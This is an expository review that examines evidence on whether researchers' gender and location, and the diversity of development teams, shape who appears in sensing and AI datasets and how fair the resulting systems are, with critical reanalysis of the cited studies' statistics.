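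Even a small error rate distorts the results. Suppose 25 percent of a field's authors are women and the software mislabels 7 percent of each gender. It will report 28.5 percent women, because there are three times as many men to mislabel, and about 18 percent of the people it labels as women will be men. If studies by women had 10 percentage points more women participants than studies by men, the measured difference would be about 8 points. Random errors therefore tend to make the association between author and participant gender look weaker. Errors that mainly affect names from one region could make it look weaker or stronger, because participants also differ between regions.

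Researchers' race is even harder to study. Hupont and colleagues did not count race, religion, disability or sexual orientation because, they argue, there is no ethical basis for inferring them from names and employers. It therefore remains unknown whether Black researchers in sensing recruit more Black participants. The answer would matter because some sensors, such as pulse oximeters, can be less accurate on darker skin.

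### Where researchers work and where participants live

Location is the only characteristic for which sensing papers offer evidence. In Yfantidou and colleagues' review of IMWUT papers, only three of 49 papers had participants from outside their authors' own countries.

Researchers in human–computer interaction, a neighbouring field, also tend to study people from the country where they work, because those are the people they can reach. Linxen and colleagues examined papers from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, the field's main conference. Of the 1,076 papers that stated participants' countries, 81 percent studied people from the country where the authors worked, according to *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023). About 73 percent of the papers had Western samples.

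Septiandri and colleagues did the same kind of analysis for FAccT, the leading conference on fairness in AI, which is not mainly about sensing. Of 416 papers from 2018 to 2022, 128 had human participants from identifiable countries. In 84 percent of these, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63 percent they all came from the United States.

One cause is that its researchers often download a dataset instead of recruiting anyone. They return to the same few sources, such as American census records and criminal justice data. A German credit dataset of 1,000 people appeared in 13 papers, and the team counted it as 13,000 participants to reflect that reuse. The papers that added some variety were those whose authors had interviewed or surveyed people locally. The location of authors can therefore matter a great deal when they collect their own data and much less when they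 download it. (Septiandri and colleagues found no evidence that authors' countries, sample sizes or types of dataset explained why FAccT samples were more skewed than CHI ones.)

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *WEIRD ICWSM*, found much less of a skew at ICWSM, a conference on social media research, where 37 percent of 420 papers used only Western data. The comparison understates ICWSM's skew, because many of its papers analyse accounts whose owners' countries are unknown. The researchers assumed that these users were spread across countries in proportion to the platform's popularity in each. A million Twitter users of unknown origin thus count as a worldwide sample, even if most are American. Without this assumption, the samples were more Western.

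They also found that papers whose authors worked in more than one country tended to study less democratic countries. International teams may widen the range of people studied, or the choice of sample may come first, since a researcher who already wants to study Iran or Vietnam has good reason to find a co-author who knows the country.

Sensing teams usually collect their own data, as CHI researchers often do, so moving some of the research to new countries would almost automatically change who is in the datasets. It would do less for other kinds of diversity, since a university laboratory in Nairobi or Lima that recruited its own students would still be adding young, educated people.

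### Women authors and women participants

Exercise physiology is a reasonable stand-in for sensing on the question of gender, since its researchers often record movement and heart rate in small groups of healthy volunteers. Its authors are also mostly men. Meaghan MacNutt of the University of British Columbia (UBC) told UBC Magazine, in *UBC study finds research in exercise physiology still fails women*, that the field's gender balance is closer to that of physics or computer science than to that of other health sciences.

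*Underrepresentation of women in exercise science and physiology research* (2023), by researchers at Marquette University in Milwaukee, analyses 972 articles from three journals and compares 1991 with 2021.

| Average share of women | 1991 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, all articles | 21.9% | 36.3% |
| Participants, articles with a man as last author | 19.9% | 31.6% |
| Participants, articles with a woman as last author | 34.3% | 51.7% |
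| Authors | 16.4% | 30.9% |
| Members of editorial boards | 13.3% | 41.5% |

In 2021, the correlation between the share of women among an article's authors and among its participants was 0.42. That is a strong link for data of this kind, but authors' gender accounts for only about 18 percent (0.42 squared) of the variation between articles in the share of women among participants.

The individual studies were less balanced than the averages suggest. Jessica Linde, the lead author, told the American Physiological Society that studies with a woman as last author include equal numbers of men and women. That is true of the average, 52 percent, but the standard deviation was 33 points. It would have been far smaller if most of these studies had been evenly split. The same average can come from a mixture of studies with only women, studies with only men, and some in between.

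The Marquette team concludes that having as many women as men among authors and editors, and encouraging men to study both sexes, could resolve the shortage of women participants. The team's own figures suggest that the change in authors would not be enough. The averages in the table imply that women were last authors of about 23 percent of the 2021 articles. If that share rose to 50 percent and nothing else changed, the average share of women participants would be about 42 percent. Even this estimate rests on a generous assumption, that the last author's gender causes the whole difference between articles with women and men as last authors.

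The figures also imply that women were last authors of about 14 percent of the 1991 articles. The rise to 23 percent explains less than 2 of the 14 percentage points by which women's share of participants grew. Most of that growth happened because studies led by men recruited far more women than before, as did studies led by women. Women may still have influenced the studies led by men, because the proportion of papers by all-male teams fell from 51 to 18 percent.

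Niazi and colleagues (2026) at UBC later reviewed 629 articles published from 2018 to 2020 in six exercise physiology journals. Only men took part in 46 percent of the studies, and only women in 8 percent. Women made up 27 percent of authors and 16 percent of senior authors. Studies with more women among their authors were more likely to include women as participants.

Niazi and colleagues scored how each article wrote about sex and gender against an international standard, the Sex and Gender Equity in Research (SAGER) guidelines. The typical article met 29 percent of the recommendations that applied to it. Articles with women authors used clearer language but otherwise did about as badly. Researchers who studied only women said so plainly in 79 percent of articles and gave a reason in 69 percent, compared with 12 and 5 percent for those who studied only men. MacNutt's team concludes that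 researchers still treat men as the standard human body, and that women do this as often as men.

These findings are compatible, because a woman who runs a laboratory may recruit more women and still report her results in the way that is usual in her field. So a more balanced sensing team might produce a more balanced dataset but still publish a single accuracy figure for everyone, as most teams do.

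Sport and exercise medicine shows a smaller association. A BMJ blog post on an audit of the field's articles reports 8.5 percent more women participants when women were both first and last authors. Women made up 10 percent of the more than 7.5 million people in the studies, but a few very large studies of men could explain that low share.

### Heart trials and medical journals

Clinical trials are further from sensing, but there are far more of them. Bley and colleagues collected 1,593 cardiovascular trials published from 2018 to 2024, with 1.86 million participants. Women made up 41.3 percent of participants in trials with a woman as first or last author, and 36.4 percent in the others.

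The 5-point gap pools all the participants in each group of trials, so it mostly reflects the largest trials, because the largest quarter supplied 90 percent of the participants. The share of women also varies by disease. Women were 28 percent of participants in trials on blocked heart arteries and 46 percent in trials on atrial fibrillation. If women tend to lead trials on diseases that affect more women, the gap could appear even if women and men recruit in the same way.

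Bley and colleagues compared each trial with the patients it was meant to represent. Their participation-prevalence ratio is, roughly, women's share of the participants divided by women's share of the people in that region who have the disease. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match, and the researchers treat anything from 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate. For example, they assume that women are 42 percent of patients with the form of heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly, so a trial of it with 30 percent women scores 0.71.

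| Ratio of women in the trial to women with the disease | Woman as first author | Woman as last author |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 (too few women) | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 (adequate) | 38.8% | 27.8% |
| Above 1.2 (more women than expected) | 44.0% | 31.5% |

The association remains after the adjustment, so which diseases women authors study does not fully explain it. But the correlation between the share of women among authors and the ratio was a weak 0.2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. Women authors were also most common in trials where women were overrepresented, so having more women authors is linked to having more women in the sample, but not necessarily to a sample that matches the patients. Bley and colleagues say their design cannot show cause.

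A trend over time does not explain the result either. Women's share of all authors rose from 35 to 41 percent over the seven years, while the ratio barely moved. This is not evidence against an effect of authorship, because an effect this small would have raised the ratio too little to notice.

Merriman, Galizia and colleagues (2021), in *The gender and geography of publishing*, tested whether authors' gender predicted five kinds of reporting on sex and gender in 280 research articles from 14 medical and global health journals. They left out studies of conditions that affect only one sex. The odds that an article discussed sex or gender were 2.4 times as high when women were both first and last authors as when men were. The two groups of articles did not differ significantly on the other four measures, such as whether the article stated participants' gender or analysed differences between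 men and women.

If 35 percent of the articles led by men discussed sex or gender, an odds ratio of 2.4 would mean that about 56 percent of those led by women did, or 1.6 times the share. The confidence interval ran from 1.06 to 5.35, and with five independent measures there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold by luck. Still, Bley and colleagues found the same pattern in a subsample of 632 heart trials. Articles with a woman as first or last author were more likely to mention sex or gender in the discussion section (28 against 16 percent), but no more likely to break down the main results by sex.

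Some results in Merriman and colleagues' tables point the other way. Articles with at least one woman in a leading position had about half the odds of stating participants' gender, compared with articles led only by men. This difference probably arises because the researchers did not adjust for journal. Women were first authors on 45 percent of the research articles in global health journals and 32 percent in general medical journals, and the global health journals stated participants' gender much less often (57 against 91 percent).

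A comparable test in sensing would take little work, because the papers already list their authors and some report participants' gender. In the original IMWUT review, 42 papers reported gender. By the standard formula, that is just enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one in exercise physiology. Detecting one as weak as the one in the heart trials would take about 190 papers.

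### What else could produce the link

The most obvious alternative explanation is the choice of topic. An exercise physiologist who studies pregnancy or the menstrual cycle will recruit only women. If women choose such topics more often, their studies will include more women on average, even if men and women studying the same question recruit the same way.

The published figures for exercise physiology do not rule out that women-led studies have a higher average share of female participants only because more of them are women-only studies. If studies led by women were otherwise identical to those led by men, about 29 percent of them would have to be additional women-only studies to raise the average from 31.6 to 51.7 percent. Given the proportions that Niazi and colleagues report, women would then have to lead about two-thirds of all women-only studies while holding 16 percent of senior positions.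 That is possible but seems high, so subject choice probably explains part of the gap.

The distinction matters for sensing because the benefits differ. A women-led team that develops a sensor for hot flushes adds a dataset the field badly needs, but that work does not make a step counter trained on data from other people more accurate.

Age is another possible explanation. Women who run laboratories are probably younger on average than men who do, because women have reached senior posts in larger numbers only recently. Younger researchers of either gender trained when journals and funders already expected mixed samples. A comparison that ignores age could therefore mistake a generational difference for a gender difference. Researchers could check by comparing men and women who started their laboratories in the same years.

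Since 1993, American law has required clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women. The Marquette comparison of 1991 with 2021 spans that change. If women lead more publicly funded trials and men lead more company trials, the effect of the funder's rules would look like an effect of the author's gender. Bley and colleagues did not record who paid for each trial.

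Women who lead laboratories also tend to have more women on their teams. In the UBC review, articles with women as senior authors had 72 percent more women among the co-authors. In the journals that Merriman and colleagues read, women were 54 percent of the co-authors on research articles with a woman as last author and 34 percent on those with a man. These studies therefore cannot separate the leader's influence from that of the rest of the team, or of students who volunteer because a friend works in the laboratory.

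### What researchers choose to study

Authors also influence a field through the questions they ask. Hupont and colleagues grouped the author keywords of affective computing papers, separately for papers led by women and by men. In the journal, both groups had much the same main topic. Speech analysis was a second major topic for women, and physiological signals and brain recordings formed well-developed topics only in women's papers. At the conference, facial expression and computational modelling stood out only in men's papers, and personality only in women's.

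Hupont and colleagues conclude that researchers' characteristics influence the diversity of topics, though they acknowledge elsewhere that they found only correlations. The topic lists are short, the topics that separate men from women differ between the two outlets, and the team did not test whether the gender differences could be due to chance. The algorithm also had only 133 journal papers by women, compared with 342 by men, and the same method can find different clusters in samples of different sizes.

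They also found that the conference's variety of topics rose and fell with its variety of countries, with peaks in 2015 and 2019 and dips in 2017 and 2021. The size of the conference may explain this, because a year with more papers will usually have more countries and topics, and the indexes do not correct for the number of papers.

Outside sensing, *Gender Disparities in Contributions, Leadership, and Collaboration* reports that women in software research are more active in areas that focus on people. Similarly, Nesta's 2019 study of AI papers found that British papers from 2012 and 2015 with at least one woman author were more applied and more concerned with social questions, and that terms such as fairness, health and gender were more prominent in them. The study predates the current generation of AI and the growth of fairness research. It also compared teams that had already chosen their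 subjects, and the subject may have influenced who joined the team. For example, a computer scientist who works on mental health is likely to collaborate with psychologists, and psychology has many more women than computer science.

Patents offer a somewhat better comparison, because researchers can compare inventors within the same area. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, analysed the text of US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. All-female teams were 35 percent more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, and the pattern held across research areas. Field choice is therefore a less complete explanation, but women still chose which problems to work on within each area. The finding also concerns the purpose of an invention, not whether its inventors tested it on a balanced group.

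Truffa and Wong came closer to an experiment in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*. They studied 76 American universities that had admitted only men before they began admitting women. Because the universities made this change at different times, Truffa and Wong could compare those that had already switched with those that had not, which removes trends that affected all universities at once. Research on gender-related subjects increased after women arrived.

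They studied a change in the student body, so their results do not directly test whether women researchers do different work. The results do suggest that the people around researchers can affect what they study. Because sensing studies recruit many of their participants on campus, a department with many women students would have more women among both its future authors and its volunteers, even if a researcher's gender made no difference to whom they recruited.

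## Experiments and interviews with development teams

Studies of authorship compare authors with participants and never test a system, so they cannot show whether a diverse team builds a fairer one. Other researchers have given developers identical tasks and compared what they produced, or interviewed developers about their work. None of the experiments involved sensing. The tasks were predicting maths scores, moderating online comments and planning a loan system. The interviews are slightly more relevant, because two of the four projects they cover used cameras to interpret people's hands or faces.

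### One prediction task, about 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest experiment. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict a person's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people, giving 8.2 million predictions in total. The data came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. People in the survey had taken a standardised test, so the researchers could measure the programs' errors against their true scores.

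About 80 percent of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average. The others were 60 freelancers with an average of 3.9 years. (Sixty is nearer 15 percent of the total than 20, so one of these figures is slightly off.)

The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

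| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Biased sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered plan for the trial, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes the biased sample as a "dataset of convenience" with a realistic selection bias against women. They planned to test every program on a representative population, because companies often train a model on whatever data is handy and then use it on everyone. They also randomly varied the rewards within each group, for example by changing how accurate a student's program had to be to pass.

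The test data included an audit, in which pairs of candidates were identical except for gender. Any difference between their predicted scores must come from the program's use of gender. The audit alone cannot show whether a program is fair, so the researchers also needed the true scores to tell bias from accuracy. A program that ignores gender passes the audit but can still underrate women if it relies on something that differs between men and women, such as years of full-time work. And if women with a given education and job really did score lower on the test, an accurate program would predict a lower score for them.

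Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came through its effect on the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with the representative sample worked more hours and responded more strongly to the rewards, presumably because an extra hour of work improves a program more when the data is good.

The data would have mattered less in this experiment if the biased sample had been less skewed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a skewed sample can outweigh differences between engineers than that it always does.

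The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The engineers who understood the guidance may also have been more skilled, so their success does not show what the guidance would do for everyone.

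### The engineers' gender and race

Cowgill and colleagues also compared engineers by gender, race and score on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link women or men with careers. They found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low implicit bias wrote less biased programs.

This part of the study was observational, because researchers can randomly assign datasets but not gender or race. Women in a machine-learning bootcamp may differ from the men there in training, experience or motivation. These differences could hide a real effect of gender or create a false one.

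The sample size also limits what the null result can rule out. The engineers were 71 percent men and 29 percent women; 52 percent were East Asian, 28 percent White, 15 percent Indian and about 5 percent Black or Latino. By the standard formula, a comparison of roughly 120 women with 290 men has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. A difference between the 20 or so Black and Latino engineers and everyone else would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected. The paper gives no effect sizes or margins of error for these comparisons. The null result is good evidence against a large difference in bias between men and women, but weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers.

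The engineers' demographics did matter in another way, because their programs' prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. If one man's program overrated a candidate, another man's program was more likely than a woman's to overrate the same candidate. Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program therefore gave more accurate results than averaging those of two men's programs. The registered plan mentions a comparison of programmers by demographic group but not correlated errors, so this finding needs replication more than the main result does.

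The press coverage turned a finding about pairs into one about individuals. VentureBeat, a technology news site, first reported that White men were "the worst at reducing AI bias", then corrected the headline and text for misinterpreting the paper. The corrected story explains that individuals were about equally biased and that men were more likely to make the same errors as other men. But it still offers reasons for a "gender disparity", such as a tendency for women in computer science to feel that they must be perfect, although the paper found no difference in bias between men and women to explain. It also concludes that diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases", which goes further than the result supports.

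*Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020), an account of a talk by Cowgill written for an MIT research centre, reports that both biased data and biased programmers affected the outcomes, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. This account, too, is easy to misread, because the explanation concerns how hard the programmers worked rather than their prejudice or demographic background.

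### What averaging can fix

A short calculation shows why correlated errors matter for accuracy and why reducing them may do little for fairness. Suppose two engineers' programs are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Each program's errors have variance s², and the correlation between the two programs' errors is r. The error of the averaged prediction is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

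(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2.

If r is 1, the programs make identical errors and averaging achieves nothing. If r is 0, averaging halves the variance.

If both programs also underrate women by 5 points on average, averaging their predictions leaves that bias at 5 points. The table uses s = 10 and invented correlations of 0.6 for two men and 0.2 for a man and a woman.

| Prediction | Variance of random error | Typical random error | Women underrated by |
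|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 100 | 10 points | 5 points |
| Average of two men | 80 | 8.9 points | 5 points |
| Average of a man and a woman | 60 | 7.7 points | 5 points |

The mixed pair's system is more accurate, but it puts female job applicants at the same average disadvantage. The pair would reduce the bias only if its members were biased by different amounts or in opposite directions, and Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women's programs were less biased than men's. If the engineers all learned the bias from the same skewed sample, as the main result suggests, adding engineers of any background would not remove it.

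However, averaging can narrow a subgroup gap that comes from random error. Suppose the typical error is 10 points for men and 15 for women, a gap of 5 points. With the same correlations as before, averaging two men's programs narrows the gap to 4.5 points, and averaging a man's and a woman's narrows it to 3.9. In both cases, the error for women is still one and a half times that for men. Whether the mixed pair is fairer therefore depends on whether fairness is measured as a difference, a ratio or an average bias against one group.

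In larger teams, a few people can provide much of the benefit. Suppose each engineer's variance is 100, and the correlation is 0.6 between any two engineers of the same gender and 0.2 between any two of different genders. The variance of the average is then 64 for ten men, 57 for nine men and one woman, and 44 for five men and five women. The first woman provides more than a third of the improvement that five would.

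Both these calculations and the experiment describe teams that combine separate predictions. In the experiment, each engineer worked alone, and the researchers paired their predictions afterwards. Real teams more often discuss the problem and build one model together. Discussion might let a woman's different approach improve the model, or she might give way to the majority, in which case the team would lose the variety that made averaging useful.

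### Whose labels train the model

Other experiments that measure finished systems vary the people who label the data instead of the engineers. They are about content moderation, where software decides which comments to remove. Men and women may disagree about which comments are offensive, so one might expect a model trained on women's labels to work better for women.

*Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) reports almost no such effect. Classifiers trained on men's labels caught 42 percent of the comments that women had labelled offensive and 46 percent of those that men had. Classifiers trained on women's labels caught 43 and 47 percent, respectively. Comments that offended women seem to have been harder for the software to recognise, whichever group's labels it was trained on. That would happen if, for example, women's labels were less consistent with one another.

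In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of comments that were nearly the same except for the group they mentioned, such as a religion or a gender. The workers judged whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. The study used the 1,500 pairs on which earlier workers had disagreed most, so its results probably overstate disagreement about ordinary comments.

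Education and politics affected the answers, but gender did not. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose schooling ended at high school as for university graduates. The results for age are hard to use, because the table shows that older workers were less likely to accept unequal treatment, but the text describes the opposite.

Models trained on one group's judgments did not usually predict that group's judgments better than models trained on another group's. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict. Results improved when the researchers trained a separate model for each demographic group and combined them with equal weight, instead of training one model that weighted each label equally. The combined model was better at predicting the views of people in particular combinations of groups.

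Part of this improvement could come from averaging, which can reduce error even when the models learn from similar people. A fairer test would compare the combined model with an average of models trained on randomly chosen sets of workers. If the model based on demographic groups still did better, the workers' backgrounds would explain the difference.

Both experiments vary only the labellers, so their results are easier to interpret than Cowgill and colleagues' comparison of engineers. But they test labels on comments, where there is no correct answer apart from people's opinions. The closest parallel in sensing is therefore emotion recognition rather than activity recognition, where a label such as "walking" has a correct answer.

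### Ranking features for a loan system

Bias can also enter before anyone collects data, when a team decides what to build. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, studied this stage with 54 software students working in 27 pairs. Each pair received a list of 24 possible features for a fictional bank's AI system for approving loans. Three reviewers from outside the research team had agreed beforehand that eight features promoted fairness, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. One feature would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

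The students spent about an hour discussing the features and rated each from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Afterwards they privately filled in a form that included optional questions about sexual orientation. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQ, and in 14 neither did.

| Average number of decisions per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rejected (rated 1), out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
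| Unfair features given a middle rating, out of 8 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fair features given top priority (rated 4), out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fair features given a middle rating, out of 8 | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Decisions in favour of fairness, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Decisions against fairness, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

Pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected about one more unfair feature than other pairs, but they were less likely to give fair features top priority, which the paper's title does not reflect. Their total fairness score was therefore only 0.42 points higher, out of a possible 16.

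The difference in rejections is also narrower than it sounds. Subtracting the rejections and middle ratings from the eight unfair features leaves about 1.5 top-priority ratings per pair with an LGBTQ member and 1.4 per pair without one. Both groups therefore approved unfair features about equally often, but they differed in whether they rejected the rest with a 1 or gave them a 2 or 3. This could matter a good deal in a real project, because a feature rated 2 stays on the list and may return when there is time to build it.

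Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was small. With groups of 13 and 14 pairs, the difference in rejections would be significant at the usual 5 percent level only if pairs typically differed from their group's average by less than about 1.2 features, which seems a demanding condition for ratings of eight features. The difference in decisions against fairness is fewer than two decisions across all 13 pairs. That is about as large as an apparent counting error in the averages for the other 14 pairs, which add up to 225 decisions about fair and unfair features when only 224 were possible.

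The researchers paired the students at random and classified the pairs by sexual orientation only afterwards. They had also asked about gender, race, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic background, but chose sexual orientation because it split the pairs almost evenly. That is a sensible reason, and asking in advance would have pressed students to reveal something private. But because the researchers could not assign sexual orientation at random, the two groups of pairs may have differed in other ways, such as the number of women. Some students may also have left the question about sexual orientation blank, which would put pairs in the wrong group and make any real difference look smaller.

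The written comments were consistent with the ratings. Pairs with an LGBTQ member wrote more about inclusion and discrimination, although one also mentioned increasing the bank's profit. The other pairs wrote more about the project's value and legal limits, but four of them preferred not to comment, so their reasons are unknown.

Nobody built the loan system, so the experiment cannot show whether different ratings would have led to different decisions about borrowers. The participants were also student volunteers, who had less to lose by rejecting a profitable feature than a bank employee would. At most, the study gives a reason to test professionals, with more pairs and groups that are comparable in other respects.

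### What members of four AI teams reported

de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked people who build AI systems for a living. In June and July 2024 they questioned 25 professionals on four projects at one software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. Three answered in writing and the others in interviews. One project translated Brazilian Sign Language from video, and another detected the outline of a person's lips so that a robotic device could apply lipstick, partly for people with motor or visual impairments. The other two concerned industrial models for an oil company and language models for education.

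The researchers grouped the answers into six roles of team diversity:

- More perspectives help a team to notice bias.
- Working with different colleagues builds empathy for users.
- Members of excluded groups recognise discrimination that others treat as a rare exception.
- Decisions about goals and data take more users into account.
- Varied expertise helps with problems that have several causes.
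- Diversity acts as a standing safeguard, because more people question assumptions.

The roles overlap, and de Souza Santos and colleagues describe them as connected. The most useful answers describe actual events. Several people described the effect of working with a deaf colleague, presumably on the sign-language project. One said that the colleague's involvement had "completely changed the way we worked", and another that it had led the team to rethink how users would interact with the system. One professional's team had revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin.

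Other answers are predictions. One participant said that an all-White team might not have anyone sensitive enough to notice racial bias. That may well be true, but the team was hypothetical. Of the 25 participants, 20 were White and only one was Black. General statements such as "diversity of thoughts can open more possibilities" show that a participant values diversity, but not that diversity changed the product.

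The interviews support the claim that these professionals think diversity helped, and they suggest how it might help. A report that a colleague's experience changed a design is reasonable evidence that such changes happen, but it cannot show how often they happen, whether the team would have found the problem anyway, or whether the finished system worked better for deaf users. The researchers did not measure any systems or compare diverse projects with less diverse ones.

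The answers may also lean positive. The researchers knew who the participants were, and acknowledge that people may have given socially acceptable answers. Nobody reported conflict or poor communication in diverse teams, although earlier studies have found both. The questions were about how diversity affects bias, which invited examples of benefits more than problems. Some details of the study are also unreliable. The paper reports a shortest interview of 23 minutes and a total recording time of under five hours, but 22 interviews of at least 23 minutes would take more than eight hours.

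A related paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), lists a lack of team diversity as one of six warning signs that a project may be heading for unfairness. It describes the same four projects, interview dates and mix of 25 participants, and some of its quotations are the same remarks, translated slightly differently. It therefore adds detail but not a second group of interviewees.

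Its other warning signs are oversimplified contexts, unbalanced data, poor measures of performance, casual testing and a lack of awareness of how users differ. Its examples come closer than anything else in these studies to showing a decision about a sensing dataset. One participant described using images of people against a plain background that contrasted with their clothing and skin tone, which makes the model's task easier but leaves the system unreliable in a crowded shopping mall. Another suggested that turning images black and white would work for now but could cause problems later.

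The researchers also read messages in two of the company's online discussion groups and examined testing documents, which gave them something to check the interviews against. But the documents came from the oil project, which has the least to do with people's bodies, so the researchers could not use them to confirm that a less diverse team had recorded a narrower range of people for the projects that used cameras.

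### What carries over to sensing

The result most likely to apply to sensing is that biased data matters more than who writes the program. Engineers who work with motion signals or voices also train their models on whatever sample they have, and the experiment on emotional speech showed that an unbalanced sample can strongly affect errors. The finding that good data also leads engineers to put in more effort may apply too, although nobody has tested it with sensor recordings.

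Cowgill and colleagues' null result for women and minority engineers applies only to the modelling stage, because every engineer received a finished dataset. The engineers could not affect who was included, which questions they were asked or how maths ability was measured. Sensing teams often make the equivalent choices themselves. A woman whose model is as biased as a man's when both use the same data might still have recruited different people for the dataset.

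The gender audit would be hard to repeat with recordings from wrist sensors. An engineer can change "male" to "female" in a job application and leave everything else the same, but a recording has no such entry. Teams have to compare men with women, who may also differ in height, handedness or how they do the task.

The averaging formula applies to any numerical prediction, including a heart rate or a stress score. Averaging helps more when the models' errors differ more, but in sensing many errors come from the device. If a watch loses the pulse when the wearer runs, every engineer's model will have trouble with that stretch of signal. If the error correlations were 0.9 for two men and 0.8 for a mixed pair, the variances in the earlier example would be 95 and 90, a much smaller difference than between 80 and 60. Adding a second type of sensor would probably make the errors differ more than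 adding a second engineer would.

The experiment with students is relevant to early choices in a sensing project, such as whether a company should infer employees' moods from their voices at all. Balanced data cannot make up for a harmful purpose, and a team that objects at this stage could prevent harm that later accuracy tests would miss. But the students' ratings are too few to show that pairs with an LGBTQ member would object more often.

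The sign-language project is the closest parallel because its team built a video dataset and, by its members' account, learned a great deal from a deaf colleague. But a team that translates sign language without a fluent signer lacks basic expertise as well as diversity, so the example may not apply to a step counter, where a colleague's background is less connected to the technical problem. It would be more relevant to a fall detector whose developers are all under 40, because an older colleague might point out that people hold on to furniture as they fall.

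## Arguments over whether diverse teams make fairer systems

There are few experiments on development teams and none in sensing, so much of the case for diverse teams rests on argument. Some writers hold that diverse teams notice problems that others miss. Others put more trust in rules about data, which apply to any team. Critics of both argue that neither achieves much unless people from minority groups have authority over projects. Some also believe that fair access to research is a matter of justice, regardless of its effect on error rates. The same writer can hold several of these views.

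### Noticing what others miss

In *No computation without representation* (2020), Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara argue that the groups missing from datasets are also missing from computing, and that their absence from the field makes data and models more biased. They cite a 2018 survey of 169 doctoral programmes in the United States and Canada, in which 77.7 percent of computer science students were men, 2.0 percent were Black and 1.7 percent were Latinx. The last two figures are misleadingly low because 62.6 percent of the students came from abroad. If the survey counted foreign students separately, Black students were about 5 percent of the rest, still far below their share of the US population.

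The argument is mainly about decisions that come before any code, such as how to measure fairness. One common measure, statistical parity, requires a system to give the same share of people in every group a particular result. Kuhlman and colleagues point out that a system can meet this requirement and still serve a group badly, because the formula leaves out whatever made the groups' situations different. Suppose that 20 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men at a university are depressed, and a phone app flags 15 percent of each as depressed. The app satisfies parity but misses at least a quarter of the depressed women. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing how often a depression detector misses cases in each group. A team has to know that depression rates differ to see why this comparison matters, and people from the affected group may be more likely to know.

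Kuhlman and colleagues give plausible examples of how diverse teams could make systems fairer, but nobody has tested them. One concerns American health software that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The paper suggests that a diverse team "may have identified this issue" before release. This is possible, but the researchers who exposed the bias did so by comparing the scores with patients' health, a check any team could run.

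Face analysis is a better example. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, has described how face-tracking software failed to detect her face. She later led the *Gender Shades* audit, which found that commercial systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Her experience did lead to a discovery, although she made it from outside the companies that sold the systems.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, make a more careful case by asking how diversity would help. People from different backgrounds may know different things, which is useful on complex tasks with many possible approaches but much less so on tasks whose steps are fixed. Diversity can also change how a group talks, even if its members all know the same things. People who see one another as alike tend to assume that others share their knowledge, keep doubts to themselves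 and accept one another's claims too quickly. In an experiment by Phillips and colleagues that the paper cites, mixed groups did better on objective measures such as correct answers but felt less comfortable and less certain. Reviews pooling many team studies have found overall effects of diversity ranging from positive to slightly negative.

This could explain why Cowgill and colleagues found no difference between men's and women's programs, even if diversity helps elsewhere. Each engineer worked alone on a fixed task, so there was no discussion for diversity to improve. The researchers had also disguised the names of the input variables, so an engineer who knew that a career break often means childcare could not have recognised the relevant column. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga concede that many real engineering jobs are this restricted.

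Their reply is fair, but it weakens the claim that diverse teams make fairer systems. If diversity helps only in some conditions, its supporters have to say which teams it helps and at what stage of a project. In sensing, it is most likely to help before any data is collected. There is little reason to expect a benefit when a team trains a network on a public dataset with fixed labels.

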